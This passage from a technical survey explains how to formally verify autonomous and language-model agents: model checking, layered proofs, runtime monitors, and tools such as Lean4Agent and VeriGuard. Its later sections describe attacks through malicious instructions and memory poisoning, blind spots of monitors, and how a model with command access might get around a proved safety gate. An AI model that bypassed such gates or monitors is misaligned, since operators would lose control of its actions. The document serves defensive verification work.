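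So proof already has a modest use at the decision layer. The prover needs no human guidance because its premises are a few facts about each agent, not the agent's plans or reasoning cycle. But a person has to copy the checked properties into the prover's notation and can make mistakes. When Dennis and colleagues write out the property about the nine squares in full, the box covers the whole implication. That version is false because it would require the robot to visit every square again after any moment when it sees nobody. The formula they typed into the prover places the box correctly.

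### How the number of states grows

Dennis and colleagues report state counts and run times for a program that controls satellites flying in formation, but not for the less realistic rescue robot. Each satellite's agent requests a route to its position, follows that route, and switches to a second fuel line if a thruster breaks. They ran the checks on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| What AJPF checked | Reports or messages that could vary | States | Time |
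|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches its position if nothing breaks | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| It reaches its position even if one thruster breaks, assuming a repair works | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, when any of three may break | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader of four satellites moves them from a square into a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

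(The first, second and fourth results also assume that the satellites' other software responds as expected, and the third assumes that it supplies a route.)

State explosion is the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets more parts, and the inputs cause some of it. With $n$ reports that can each be present or absent, there are $2^n$ combinations every time the agent acts, so the first three checks allow 4, 16 and 256 combinations. The agent's code can refer to eight positions, three thrusters and two fuel lines per thruster. Allowing all 25 resulting reports would give about 33 million combinations at each action. Dennis and colleagues therefore selected a few reports for each check and listed them beside the result, so readers can see what it covers.

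The property being checked can also cause a state explosion. To check "if these assumptions hold, the satellite reaches its position", AJPF searches for a run that meets every assumption but in which the satellite does not reach its position. For an assumption such as "every repair eventually works", it must track whether a repair is outstanding, and $n$ assumptions of this kind can multiply the number of states by $2^n$. When Dennis and colleagues tried to include the assumptions for all three thrusters, the construction became too large to finish in a reasonable time. The second result in the table therefore covers failures of only one thruster.

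Yet 16,609 states is not many for a computer. AJPF got through only about one to seven states a second in these checks, because it runs a Java interpreter that runs the agent. Dennis and colleagues call the technology very slow and say its speed is their most urgent problem. A faster checker would make it feasible to check larger agents, but the number of states would still double with each new report.

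The satellite checks also let percepts change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. They would still catch the toy search robot's bug if sending the message counts as an action, because the sensors withdraw `found` just after the message is sent. But if a plan checked a belief and then made two belief updates in a row, they would miss a report that arrived between the updates.

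Despite these limits, the checks found gaps in the satellite program, which was not written with verification in mind but which the team had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. The program had no suitable response when a thruster broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or when a repaired thruster reported a fault again. Random tests could easily miss these cases because they depend on information changing at an awkward moment. The team added plans for both.

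Allowing every combination of reports can also produce failures that might never occur in practice. In a cruise-control example from the same paper, the checker covers the case of a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues note that a faulty sensor could report this, so it is debatable whether the case is unrealistic.

### Bigraphs and CAN-verify

AJPF checks what one interpreter does, whereas Archibald and colleagues check what the semantics of an agent language allows. They use the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), which was also used for the rover's battery proof. Earlier attempts to check agents by rewriting their states had mixed results. Archibald and colleagues cite a comparison for GOAL in which a version in Maude, a language for rewriting formulas, was too slow even for toy examples.

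An agent can be represented as a bigraph, a structure in which nodes can sit inside other nodes and links can connect nodes in different places. Separate regions contain the beliefs, desires, intentions and plans, and links connect each event to the plans that can handle it. Each rule in the semantics of CAN, the agent's programming language, becomes one or more reaction rules, which replace one pattern in the bigraph with another. The tool BigraphER applies these rules in every possible way and lists the states it reaches. The model checker PRISM then checks temporal properties of the result.

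For example, an agent that has to travel to a conference can drive or fly. It selects the plan for driving, but the first action requires the belief that the car works, which the agent lacks. The action fails, so the agent discards this plan and selects the one for flying. In the bigraph this takes more than a dozen reactions, because checking a condition or passing on a failure is a separate reaction. Using "at the next moment" in a property is therefore risky, since the next state may be in the middle of a single agent step.

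Archibald and colleagues prove that every step of a CAN agent corresponds to a finite sequence of reactions in the bigraph model. The model can therefore do whatever the agent can do, so if every run of the model satisfies a property, every run of the agent does too. The theorem leaves open whether the model can do anything else. It is a stronger result than the faithfulness of the later Event-B encoding, which concerns only syntax.

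*CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, turns this method into a tool for programmers who do not know formal logic. The programmer writes an ordinary CAN program, and CAN-verify looks for errors such as undefined actions, translates the program into a bigraph, and runs BigraphER and PRISM. By default it checks whether a task succeeds in all executions or in some, and whether it fails in all or in some. Programmers can add requirements in English with a fixed wording, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds".

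One of its examples is an unmanned aircraft that analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. The plans for both tasks require free memory and storage when the agent selects them.

| Task | Action | Needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | `collect_dust` | free memory | occupies the memory |
| | `analyse` | nothing | none |
| | `send_back` | free storage | frees both |
| Photographs | `focus_camera` | nothing | none |
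| | `save_shots` | free storage | occupies the storage |
| | `zip_shots` | free memory | frees both |

CAN-verify reports that the mission does not always succeed. It can fail if the agent selects both plans, collects the dust and then saves the photographs. Sending the dust results then requires storage, which the photograph task is occupying, and compressing the photographs requires memory, which the dust task is occupying, so neither task can continue. In Xu and colleagues' account, the programmer suspects a conflict of this kind, makes the tasks run one after the other, and runs the tool again, which now reports that the mission always succeeds. Their example does not include a counterexample listing the actions in order, which would have shown the programmer the conflict without guessing.

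The missing direction of the theorem matters in this same mission. Suppose the agent collects dust before it selects a plan for the photographs. The memory is then occupied, so that plan's condition is false. CAN's rules let the photograph task wait while the dust task continues and frees the memory, but in the bigraph encoding a concurrent program fails as soon as one branch fails. The model therefore contains failures that CAN does not. The deadlock described above is real, but in general a programmer should check a reported failure against CAN's semantics before changing the plans.

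Archibald and colleagues tried four versions of such aircraft missions. BigraphER produced between 239 and 856 states for each version in 7 to 80 seconds, and checking a property then took less than a tenth of a second. They could not check success for the version in which the dust and photograph tasks are separate intentions. CAN gives these intentions no identifiers, so a property cannot be written to identify which of the two has finished.

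Xu and colleagues model a robot that cleans and inspects a building floor by floor. As they add floors, up to about 20, the time to build the model rises exponentially from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. They consider this acceptable for a tool used at design time. The robot's behaviour may not cause the growth, since it visits the floors in a fixed order and has few choices. Larger bigraphs also take longer to match against the rules. In either case, a 21st floor requires a new check, whereas a proof by induction could cover every number of floors.

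The bigraph encoding also omits unexpected sensor reports, which AJPF handles well. In the 2022 version, the environment changes only when the agent changes it. According to Xu and colleagues, later work with the same framework covers changing environments and probabilities.

### The first applicable plan or any applicable plan

When several plans apply, CAN's semantics allows the agent to select any of them, but the Gwendolen interpreter selects the first one in the program. Model checkers based on CAN and Gwendolen can therefore return different results for the same plans.

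The rover must never run out of battery, but its original program has two plans that apply when power is low, one to move to the next waypoint and one to recharge. If a programmer writes these plans in Gwendolen and lists the recharging plan first, the interpreter always recharges at low power, and AJPF would report that the rover never believes its battery is empty. If the movement plan comes first, AJPF would find a violation. A checker for CAN would find the violation in both cases, because CAN's semantics permits the move regardless of plan order.

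Both answers are correct, but to different questions. For a rover that will run this Gwendolen interpreter, a violation that requires the second plan in the list is a false alarm. However, the AJPF result may no longer hold if someone rearranges the plans or changes the interpreter. The check over all orders avoids this problem, but it must explore more runs and may reject programs that would work.

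A cautious programmer could look for properties that hold for the interpreter's order of plans but fail for some other order, since these show that the program relies on the order. For the rover, the property holds in any order once the movement plan is repaired.

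## Verifying each layer separately and monitoring the running system

A model checker can show that a rover's agent always decides to recharge in time, but not that the rover reaches the charging station. Reaching it depends on the motors, the path planner and the terrain. To get guarantees about the whole machine, engineers usually verify each layer with a method that suits it and then try to combine the results.

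Fisher and colleagues describe a satellite that has to stay on a path. Nobody can prove that it never leaves the path, because fuel venting from a broken line can push it off. But one can split the requirement into claims about different layers:

| Claim | Layer | How to support it |
|---|---|---|
| If the satellite leaves its path, it eventually believes that it has | sensors | testing |
| If it believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return | agent | model checking or proof |
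| If it starts its path-following software, it eventually reaches the path | control | mathematical analysis of its motion |

The layers also differ in their mathematics. Control software follows differential equations, messages between programs form sequences of events, and an image classifier has error rates. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no single formalism can adequately check every aspect of a robot.

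### The Curiosity rover

Ground control makes most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, although a message between Earth and Mars takes 4 to 24 minutes. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues gave a simulated Curiosity an on-board agent, written in Gwendolen, to make these decisions. The simulation uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. The rover patrols a few waypoints. It should skip any with high radiation and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

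Cardoso and colleagues used a different method for each critical part:

| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | the model checker AJPF | after the agent executes "move to A", it eventually believes it is at A |
| Interface between agent and environment | Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an automatic theorem prover | if the wheels, arm or mast are not ready, the agent selects no actions |
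| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | CSP, a language for sequences of events, with the model checker FDR4 | whenever a node sends a task, it eventually receives a result |
| Assumptions about the environment | runtime monitors | wind speed and radiation are positive, and if both are below 5, the environment counts as "fine" |

These results depend on each other. If the agent relies on the wheels' software to report its arrival, AJPF can confirm the property in the first row only by assuming that this report eventually comes. The message check partly justifies this assumption by showing that every task gets a result. However, the result could be a failure report, so someone still has to show that the rover can drive to A.

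Cardoso and colleagues related the results informally. They used the formal models to decide what to monitor, so the monitor for wind and radiation tests the same condition that the Dafny model uses to classify the environment. They left for future work a framework that would formally link the results.

The Dafny model is also a second description of the agent's decisions, separate from the Gwendolen code. One of its invariants is that the rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high. In the model, the radiation at B decays over time. If it became too high while the rover was there, the invariant would be false whatever the agent had decided.

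### A proof about motion

The Curiosity study does not prove that the rover avoids obstacles, but *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this kind of property for wheeled robots. It uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

At each decision, their controller has three options. It can brake, stay still if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. How far is far enough? The main idea is easiest to see for a robot that drives in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the robot's speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. The motion obeys

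$$d' = -v, \qquad v' = a$$

where the prime means the rate of change over time and $a$ is $-b$, 0 or $A$. The robot needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the invariant is that the margin

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

stays positive. While the robot brakes, the margin does not change:

$$m' = -v - \frac{v}{b}\,(-b) = 0$$

While it accelerates, the margin shrinks at the rate $(1 + A/b)$ times its current speed. Over $\varepsilon$ seconds, starting from speed $v$, the total loss is

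$$\left(1 + \frac{A}{b}\right)\left(v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

So the controller may accelerate only if the margin is larger than this amount, the condition Mitsch and colleagues use. The margin then stays positive after every decision, and the robot never touches the obstacle.

Distance and speed can be any real numbers, so this short argument covers infinitely many states. It also holds for all values of $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$, so engineers who fit better brakes only have to insert a new number. On curves, KeYmaera proves that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position. This bound is enough for the rest of the proof, so KeYmaera does not need to solve the equations of motion.

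When obstacles can move, the robot cannot rule out every collision, because an obstacle can hit it while it is stopped. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove the weaker property that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. They let obstacles move in any way up to a maximum speed $V$. For example, suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Before it accelerates, it needs about 1.31 metres to a fixed obstacle but 2.46 metres to one that can move at 1 m/s. They also verify a stricter rule, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. Without that rule, it could stop right in front of a fast vehicle and still count as safe.

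Proof suits this layer because the controller has only three options and no plan library, and because speeds and distances can take infinitely many values, so the states cannot be checked one by one. The proof holds for every sequence of permitted controls, so the agent can choose any destination without invalidating it. According to Mitsch and colleagues, the proof is even compatible with a different path planner if a runtime check compares the planner's choices with the safety condition.

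Planning software can benefit from proof too. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an inspection rover that drives to the hottest location on a grid unless it has to recharge. A hazard analysis led to 28 formal requirements, which the team verified with the model checker Kind2 and with Rodin, the proof tool for Event-B. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team needed both because model checking could not verify the planner on grids larger than four by four, while proof in Event-B covered every size. However, the proof was for a more abstract planner than the one in the design.

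### Joining results with assumptions and guarantees

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract: if its inputs satisfy an assumption $A$, its outputs eventually satisfy a guarantee $G$. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed such contracts as a way to connect results from different methods, and Luckcuck and colleagues developed the idea further. When the output of component 1 is the input of component 2, their simplest rule is

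$$\frac{A_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond G_1 \qquad A_2 \Rightarrow \Diamond G_2 \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2}{A_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond G_2}$$

The statement below the line follows from the three above it. The important premise, $G_1 \Rightarrow A_2$, means that the first component delivers what the second one needs.

Luckcuck and colleagues apply their contracts to a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. Two of its components are a program that classifies radiation readings and a Gwendolen agent that decides where to go. In a simplified form, their contracts are:

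| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor program | the reading is at least 0 | the status is green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 |
| Agent | the status is green, orange or red | if the status is orange or red, the agent sends the rover to the exit |

They proved the sensor program correct by hand, using Hoare triples, and checked the agent with AJPF. The sensor program's guarantee implies the agent's assumption, so together the two results show that if the reading is 120 or more, the agent eventually sends the rover to the exit.

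Now suppose a technician fits a new sensor whose unit is a thousand times larger, so a dangerous reading of 300 becomes 0.3. This is still at least 0, as the contract assumes. The sensor program correctly classifies it as green, and the agent correctly continues its inspection. Both results and their combination still hold, but the rover stays in dangerous radiation because the thresholds depended on an assumption about units that was missing from the contract.

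The rover's navigation is an example of a doubtful interface. Luckcuck and colleagues tested it in 47 simulated runs, in which the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average and 43 centimetres away in the worst run. They concluded that the component met its contract, although the worst run exceeded their tolerance of 25 centimetres. They also report a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, from which they infer that the rover nearly always stops about 21 centimetres away. That figure is inconsistent with the best and worst runs, at 8 and 43 centimetres, which alone imply a standard deviation of at least 3.7 centimetres. If a radiation reading were valid only within 25 centimetres of a waypoint, the agent could believe it had inspected a waypoint when it had not.

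Contracts can also contain mistakes. One guarantee is meant to send the rover to the exit if the radiation is dangerous or if there is no waypoint after the current one. The printed formula instead requires, for every number $i$, that the rover go to the exit if the radiation is dangerous or there is no waypoint $i+1$. Since there is no waypoint 101, the case $i = 100$ requires the rover to head for the exit at all times. Another guarantee requires it to inspect any uninspected waypoint it reaches. No agent that sends one command at a time can meet both, and a prover could derive anything from the two together, as with the careless GOAL specification. The mistake did not affect the AJPF check, because Luckcuck and colleagues translated the guarantees by hand and checked the intended versions.

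A developer can replace a component with any other that meets the same contract. Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrate this with a second version of the agent, written in Dafny and verified by an automatic theorem prover. The proof covers the decision layer, but the program is an ordinary loop with no beliefs, goals or plans. The proof also guarantees less than it appears to, because the program returns a list of commands, and after a dangerous reading the list only has to contain the command to go to the exit. At an uninspected waypoint, the program as printed puts the inspection first, so a rover that executed the list in order would inspect the waypoint before leaving.

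### Monitoring the decision layer

Because assumptions about the environment can fail during operation, engineers add monitors that check them while the robot runs. A monitor needs a formal specification, and *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) quotes the view that writing one is "the biggest bottleneck to successful deployment" of runtime verification. Reusing a contract saves some of this work. A tool by Luckcuck and colleagues, VANDA, reads a contract and translates its guarantees into a monitoring language. For example, the rule that the agent must inspect an uninspected waypoint becomes

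$$\neg\mathit{at}(i) \lor \mathit{inspected}(i) \lor \mathit{command}(\mathit{inspect}, i)$$

The monitor is an additional ROS node that receives the relevant messages and repeatedly tests this condition. It cannot access the agent's internal state, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it is at.

VANDA generates monitors only for guarantees. Most assumptions do not need their own monitor, since they follow from another component's guarantee, but an assumption about the environment does not. For the nuclear rover, "the reading is at least 0" is such an assumption. Suppose that the sensor comes loose and returns −1. The printed sensor program classifies everything below 120 as green, so it also classifies −1 as green. To catch this, an engineer could monitor two rules:

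- Assumption: the reading is at least 0.
- Guarantee: the status is green, or the agent's command is to go to the exit.

Here is an invented run with the verdicts after each event:

| Event | Reading | Status | Agent's command | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | green | inspect waypoint 3 | no violation so far | no violation so far |
| 2 | 45 | green | move to waypoint 4 | no violation so far | no violation so far |
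| 3 | −1 | green | move to waypoint 5 | violated | no violation so far |
| 4 | 180 | orange | inspect waypoint 5 | violated at event 3 | violated |

At event 3 the agent does what its contract requires, so a monitor that checked only the guarantee would not raise an alarm. Checking the assumption separately points to a hardware fault. At event 4 the sensor works again, but the agent ignores an orange status, which points to a bug in its program.

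In 30 runs of the nuclear rover, monitors that only observed and reported violations caused negligible delay. If a monitor sends an error message to the other nodes, the agent can treat the message as a percept and respond with a plan, such as returning to the exit when a sensor fails, but that plan must also be verified.

A stronger response is to block the action. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent that handles shop returns tries to issue a refund without first verifying the return receipt, and the monitor stops it. The monitor keeps a compact record of what has happened so far, such as which checks the agent has completed or how much it has spent, rather than storing every event. Blocking a robot's command may cause harm, unlike blocking a refund, so the engineer also has to decide what the robot should do instead. Braking, for example, is a poor choice on a railway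 crossing.

### What a monitor misses

A monitor observes only the current run. If the agent has a faulty plan for blocked doors, the monitor cannot reveal the fault until the robot meets a blocked door. A model checker could have found it before the robot was switched on, if the model included blocked doors.

Monitors can also miss a component that has stopped producing output. A crashed agent sends no commands, so it breaks no rule about commands. Luckcuck and colleagues write that the system-level property holds as long as no monitor reports a violation. This claim is too strong, because their contracts require each component to *eventually* produce a correct output, and a component that produces nothing violates its contract without triggering an alarm.

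A monitor can never refute a liveness property, though it can sometimes confirm that the required event has happened. For example, when the Curiosity agent comes to believe that it is at A, the monitor can confirm that the trip succeeded. But the monitor can never confirm that whenever the satellite believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return, because the satellite may leave the path again.

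The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "The agent believes it is at A within ten minutes" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as the ten minutes are over. But if the deadline is too short, the monitor raises an alarm when the rover is merely slow.

Even a correct warning can come too late. The robot in the collision example needs one second and one metre to stop from 2 m/s, and its proof holds only if obstacles move at no more than 1 m/s. If a cyclist comes straight at the robot at 5 m/s, a monitor can detect that the assumption is broken, but the two get six metres closer in the second the robot takes to stop. If the sensors first measure the cyclist's speed at four metres, the robot is still moving when they collide. A useful monitor for this assumption needs sensors that reach far enough for the fastest obstacle the robot might meet, which may be much faster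 than $V$.

### Proof as evidence in an assurance case

A regulator may have a model-checking result, a hand proof, some simulations and a set of monitors, and must use them to decide whether the robot is safe enough. An assurance case is a structured argument for that decision. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also records the assumptions behind the argument.

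Keeping the evidence up to date takes a lot of work. If a developer changes the software and nobody repeats the proof, the argument rests on a result about an old version. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate much of this process for robots modelled in RoboChart, a notation for state machines. It works roughly as follows:

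1. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English.
2. Templates turn the requirement into a formal assertion.
3. A suitable tool checks the assertion against the model. FDR handles sequences of events, PRISM handles probabilities, and Isabelle can prove that the state machine never gets stuck.
4. Another tool inserts the result into the assurance case as evidence for the matching claim.

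The tools can repeat the last two steps automatically when the model changes, but a person has to describe the requirements again if those change. Yan and colleagues tried the method on four systems: a robot that removes screws and adapts to new types, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a battery-powered mail robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

The method has not been applied to a BDI agent, but doing so might take little work. Isabelle represents the RoboChart models as Z-Machines, the same notation that Wright and colleagues used for SimpleBDI. An invariant about an agent's beliefs could therefore support a claim in an assurance case, and Isabelle could recheck the proof whenever a programmer changed a plan.

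Automation helps only when the model changes. If someone changed the thresholds in the nuclear rover's sensor program, the tools could repeat the proof. If a technician installed the sensor that reports in a different unit, the model would stay the same and the old evidence would remain in place. An engineer reviewing the assurance case could notice the problem only if someone had listed the unit among the case's assumptions.

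## Proof for agents with learned or language-model reasoning

Every proof about an agent so far has relied on rules that a person wrote to determine which plans match an event, which conditions hold, and what a step does to the beliefs. If a neural network makes one of these choices, its weights still determine the result (apart from any random sampling), but a verifier cannot go through them case by case as it can with written rules. For a large language model, nobody has a practical way to prove even a simple invariant such as "it never chooses to drive when power is low". How much of a proof still holds depends on which choice the network makes.

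### Learned perception, plan selection and plan generation

Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that build machine learning into BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. About half use a language model. Planning gets the most attention, with 62 papers, while only eight put learning into the agent's sensing.

Perception is the easiest case for a verifier. In one early robot from the review, a classifier identifies objects and a GOAL program decides what to do. A proof about the program can treat the classifier as another source of percepts, so any property that holds for arbitrary percepts still holds. But what the agent believes is now weaker evidence of what is true. The proof that the rescue robot eventually finds the person assumed that its sensors are always right. If a classifier misses 5% of people and the robot looks once in each square, the robot finds the person only 95%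 of the time, and that figure applies only while the rubble resembles the test images. Agiollo and Omicini add that networks can be overconfident, so the classifier's own confidence score may not help much.

In plan selection, a learned selector chooses among plans that a person wrote. Some of the reviewed systems use decision trees to estimate which plan is likely to succeed, and update the trees from experience. If a safety proof allows for the choice of any applicable plan, it still holds as long as the agent gives the selector only plans whose conditions hold. The rover with the repaired movement plan never believes its battery is empty, whichever plan the selector chooses. Such a proof also remains valid after retraining, which matters for the 25 reviewed systems that update their models during operation.

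When a learned selector chooses the plans, proofs that rely on plan order no longer hold, and neither do most proofs of progress. Jensen's "ensures" rule requires a scheduler that tries every action infinitely often, but a selector that has learned to avoid failure might keep choosing an easy plan that achieves nothing.

Plan generation removes the plan library, so a proof can no longer use induction over its plans. It can rely only on facts about single actions. An invariant that every action preserves still holds, however the plan was produced. This does not help the rover, because `move_low` breaks its battery invariant. The repair added a condition to the movement plan, but a generated plan might not include that condition. The verifier would have to attach it to the action instead, so that the software prevents the rover from driving at low power under any plan.

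The alternative is to verify each plan as the model produces it. This requires plans in a formal language, but Agiollo and Omicini found that most language models in these systems write plans as ordinary text, which is hard to verify. Many systems also store beliefs as text. If the belief base contains "there may be someone under the table", it is unclear whether the agent believes `found`. The operator $B$ no longer has a definition, so the leaving requirement has no exact meaning.

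### Lean4Agent

In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the proof assistant Lean to language-model agents. They believe they are the first to do so with a language as expressive as Lean's. Lean's small kernel checks every proof, even one that a language model wrote (*Goedel-Code-Prover*, 2026).

They use Lean to describe the agent's workflow, a fixed recipe of steps. Each step has an English instruction for the language model and a list of the variables that the step reads and writes. Their library checks a workflow in three layers.

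The first layer treats the workflow as a graph and checks, for example, that execution can reach every step and that every variable has a value when a step reads it. In one faulty workflow, four searches run in parallel and the next step merges their results, but no step passes those results out of the parallel block. A compiler catches similar mistakes in ordinary programs.

The second layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition. One of the printed workflows fixes bugs in software. Apart from some conditions on tools and inputs and some labels, its contracts are:

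| Step | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the code | a problem statement | `repository_understanding` |
| Reproduce the bug | `repository_understanding` | `reproduction_evidence` |
| Fix it | both of the above | `fix_implementation_evidence` |
| Verify the fix | `reproduction_evidence`, `fix_implementation_evidence` | `fix_verification_evidence` |
| Submit the patch | `fix_implementation_evidence` | `patch_submission_evidence` |

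Each name stands for a piece of text, and the condition requires only that the text is not empty. Lean keeps a list of established facts. At each step, it checks that the list contains what the step needs, then adds what the step produces. In the trace printed for this example, Lean never removes a fact. If the check itself works the same way, it relies on the assumption that whatever the agent has established stays true, which is the assumption that hid the bug in the toy search robot.

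To connect this check with what a language model does, Wang and colleagues assume that the model can do each step. If $\Pi$ is the situation before step $v_i$, the assumption, which they call LLMExec, is

$$\Pi \models \mathit{pre}_i \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\,\Pi'.\ \Pi' = \mathrm{LLM}(v_i, \Pi) \,\land\, \Pi' \models \mathit{post}_i$$

So if the precondition holds, some possible result of the step satisfies the postcondition. Like the first property of the vacuum cleaner, this means only that the agent *can* succeed, so a model that usually fails at the step might still have this property.

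The Lean version of the assumption also has a technical flaw. As printed, it applies to every step that anyone can write down, including one whose postcondition is impossible. For such a step, the axiom asserts that an impossible situation exists, and from that Lean can prove anything, as with the careless GOAL specification. Jensen avoided the problem by requiring a proof that each specification is satisfiable. The flaw does not affect the printed check of the bug-fixing workflow, which is a computation that makes no use of the axiom. (Lean compiles and runs this computation, so the result relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.)

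The third layer examines a recorded run, or trajectory, to see whether the steps did what the second layer assumed. Lean evaluates the conditions that have exact definitions, external programs check others, and a language model judges the rest. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to fix a bug in the web framework Django. The "verify the fix" step produced some text, so its Lean condition was true, but two tests had failed. The external check and the language-model judge both detected the failures.

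Lean therefore covers the structure of the workflow and the more mechanical facts about a finished run, but not the model's own reasoning, which Wang and colleagues treat as a black box.

### What the Lean4Agent experiments measured

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 candidate workflows, and a language model also wrote their preconditions and postconditions. For each of two tasks, Wang and colleagues randomly picked three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it. Five other language models then ran the workflows on 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and on 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers.

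| Task | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) |
| Questions about papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

The check detects something useful about a workflow. GPT-5.5 scored the same software workflows, giving 2, 0 and 8 points to those that passed the check and 4, 5 and 8 to those that failed. But each group had only three workflows, and the groups may differ in other ways that affect success.

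A repair experiment avoids the second problem. In one failing software workflow, the steps could not see the earlier conversation. After Wang and colleagues let them see it, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the problems, up from 52%, and GLM-5 solved 60%, up from 48%. These gains are five and six problems out of 50, so chance could account for part of them.

When a passing workflow fails on a problem, the LeanEvolve tool uses the third layer's diagnosis to rewrite the workflow and tries again. This solved a further 7.5% of the software problems. (The rise is from 56.93% to 64.40% in the text, but from 58.27% to 65.73% when the printed tables are averaged.) It is unclear how much the formal diagnosis contributed, because the new attempts could use the test results and the figures include no plain retry for comparison. The evidence is better for a set of 20 questions about papers, all of which the agents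 had first answered wrongly. Rewriting with the diagnosis solved about 22% of these on average, compared with about 15% without it.

In a manual review of 1,460 contract conditions, 36 were wrong, and correcting them changed no verdict. Many of the failures, however, came from rules about good design. Of the 40 question-answering workflows, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 still failed without the rules for the workflow as a whole, such as the rule that the agent should judge all answer options in the same way.

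These results support using Lean4Agent to find badly designed workflows. They do not show that a passing workflow works, since agents using one still failed to fix about 42% of the bugs. These failures are consistent with the library's theorems, which do not cover whether a bug was fixed.

### VeriGuard

Instead of the workflow, a verifier can target a gate in front of the model's actions. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a safety rule in English, such as which hospital databases a given role may read, and turn it into a verified program:

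1. A language model writes a policy function in Python and a contract for it, with preconditions and postconditions.
2. A validator lists ambiguities in the rule for the user to resolve. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.
3. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If it finds a violation, the language model gets the error and tries again.

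The function checks each action before the agent performs it. If the action breaks the rule, the system can end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's response or ask the agent for a new plan. ToolGate, which Wang and colleagues compare with VeriGuard, similarly uses contracts to check individual tool calls.

The theorem here is about the code that runs, and it needs no assumption like LLMExec. However, the language model writes both the function and the contract. If both contain the same misreading of the rule, the function satisfies the contract and Nagini accepts it. The revision loop also stops after a fixed number of attempts, so an operator should confirm that the proof succeeded before relying on the function.

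Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on ten agents under attack, for example through malicious instructions or false entries in an agent's memory. They measured how many attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agents still completed. Two further tests concerned access to hospital databases and restrictions on web tasks. One baseline gave a language model the same information and asked it directly whether an action complied, which is the right comparison for judging what the verified code adds. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that VeriGuard makes agents substantially more trustworthy. However, these tests measure the whole system, while the proof covers only the policy function.

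### A proved check and a misread number

What does "this agent is formally verified" mean for such a system? Suppose a language model controls a rover and can call a tool that drives to a site and back. A gate allows the trip only if the remaining range is long enough:

```
def allow(distance, range_left):
    return 2 * distance <= range_left
```

Proving that the gate never allows a trip longer than `range_left` is trivial. But the language model has to extract that value from a written status report. If a report uses European notation and gives the range as "1,2 km", the model might read it as 12 km, and the gate would then allow trips longer than the actual range.

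| Actual range | Range the model passes on | Distance to the site | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 1.2 km | 5 km | refuses | the rover stays at the base |
| 1.2 km | 12 km | 5 km | allows | the rover stops after 1.2 km |
| 1.2 km | 0.12 km | 0.5 km | refuses | the rover misses a trip it could have made |
| 12 km | 12 km | 5 km, but the wrong site | allows | the rover returns safely from the wrong site |

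Let $r$ be the actual range, $\hat r$ the number the model passes to the gate, and $d$ the distance. The proof guarantees $2d \le \hat r$ for every trip. The rover's owner needs $2d \le r$, which follows only if we also assume $\hat r \le r$, meaning that the model never overestimates the range. The theorem still holds in the second row, where this assumption is false.

The guarantee is still useful. If every drive command goes through the gate, neither a malicious message nor mistaken reasoning can produce a trip that is too long for the number the gate received, even if the operator installs a different model. But a model that can run arbitrary commands on the rover's computer might find another way to start the motors.

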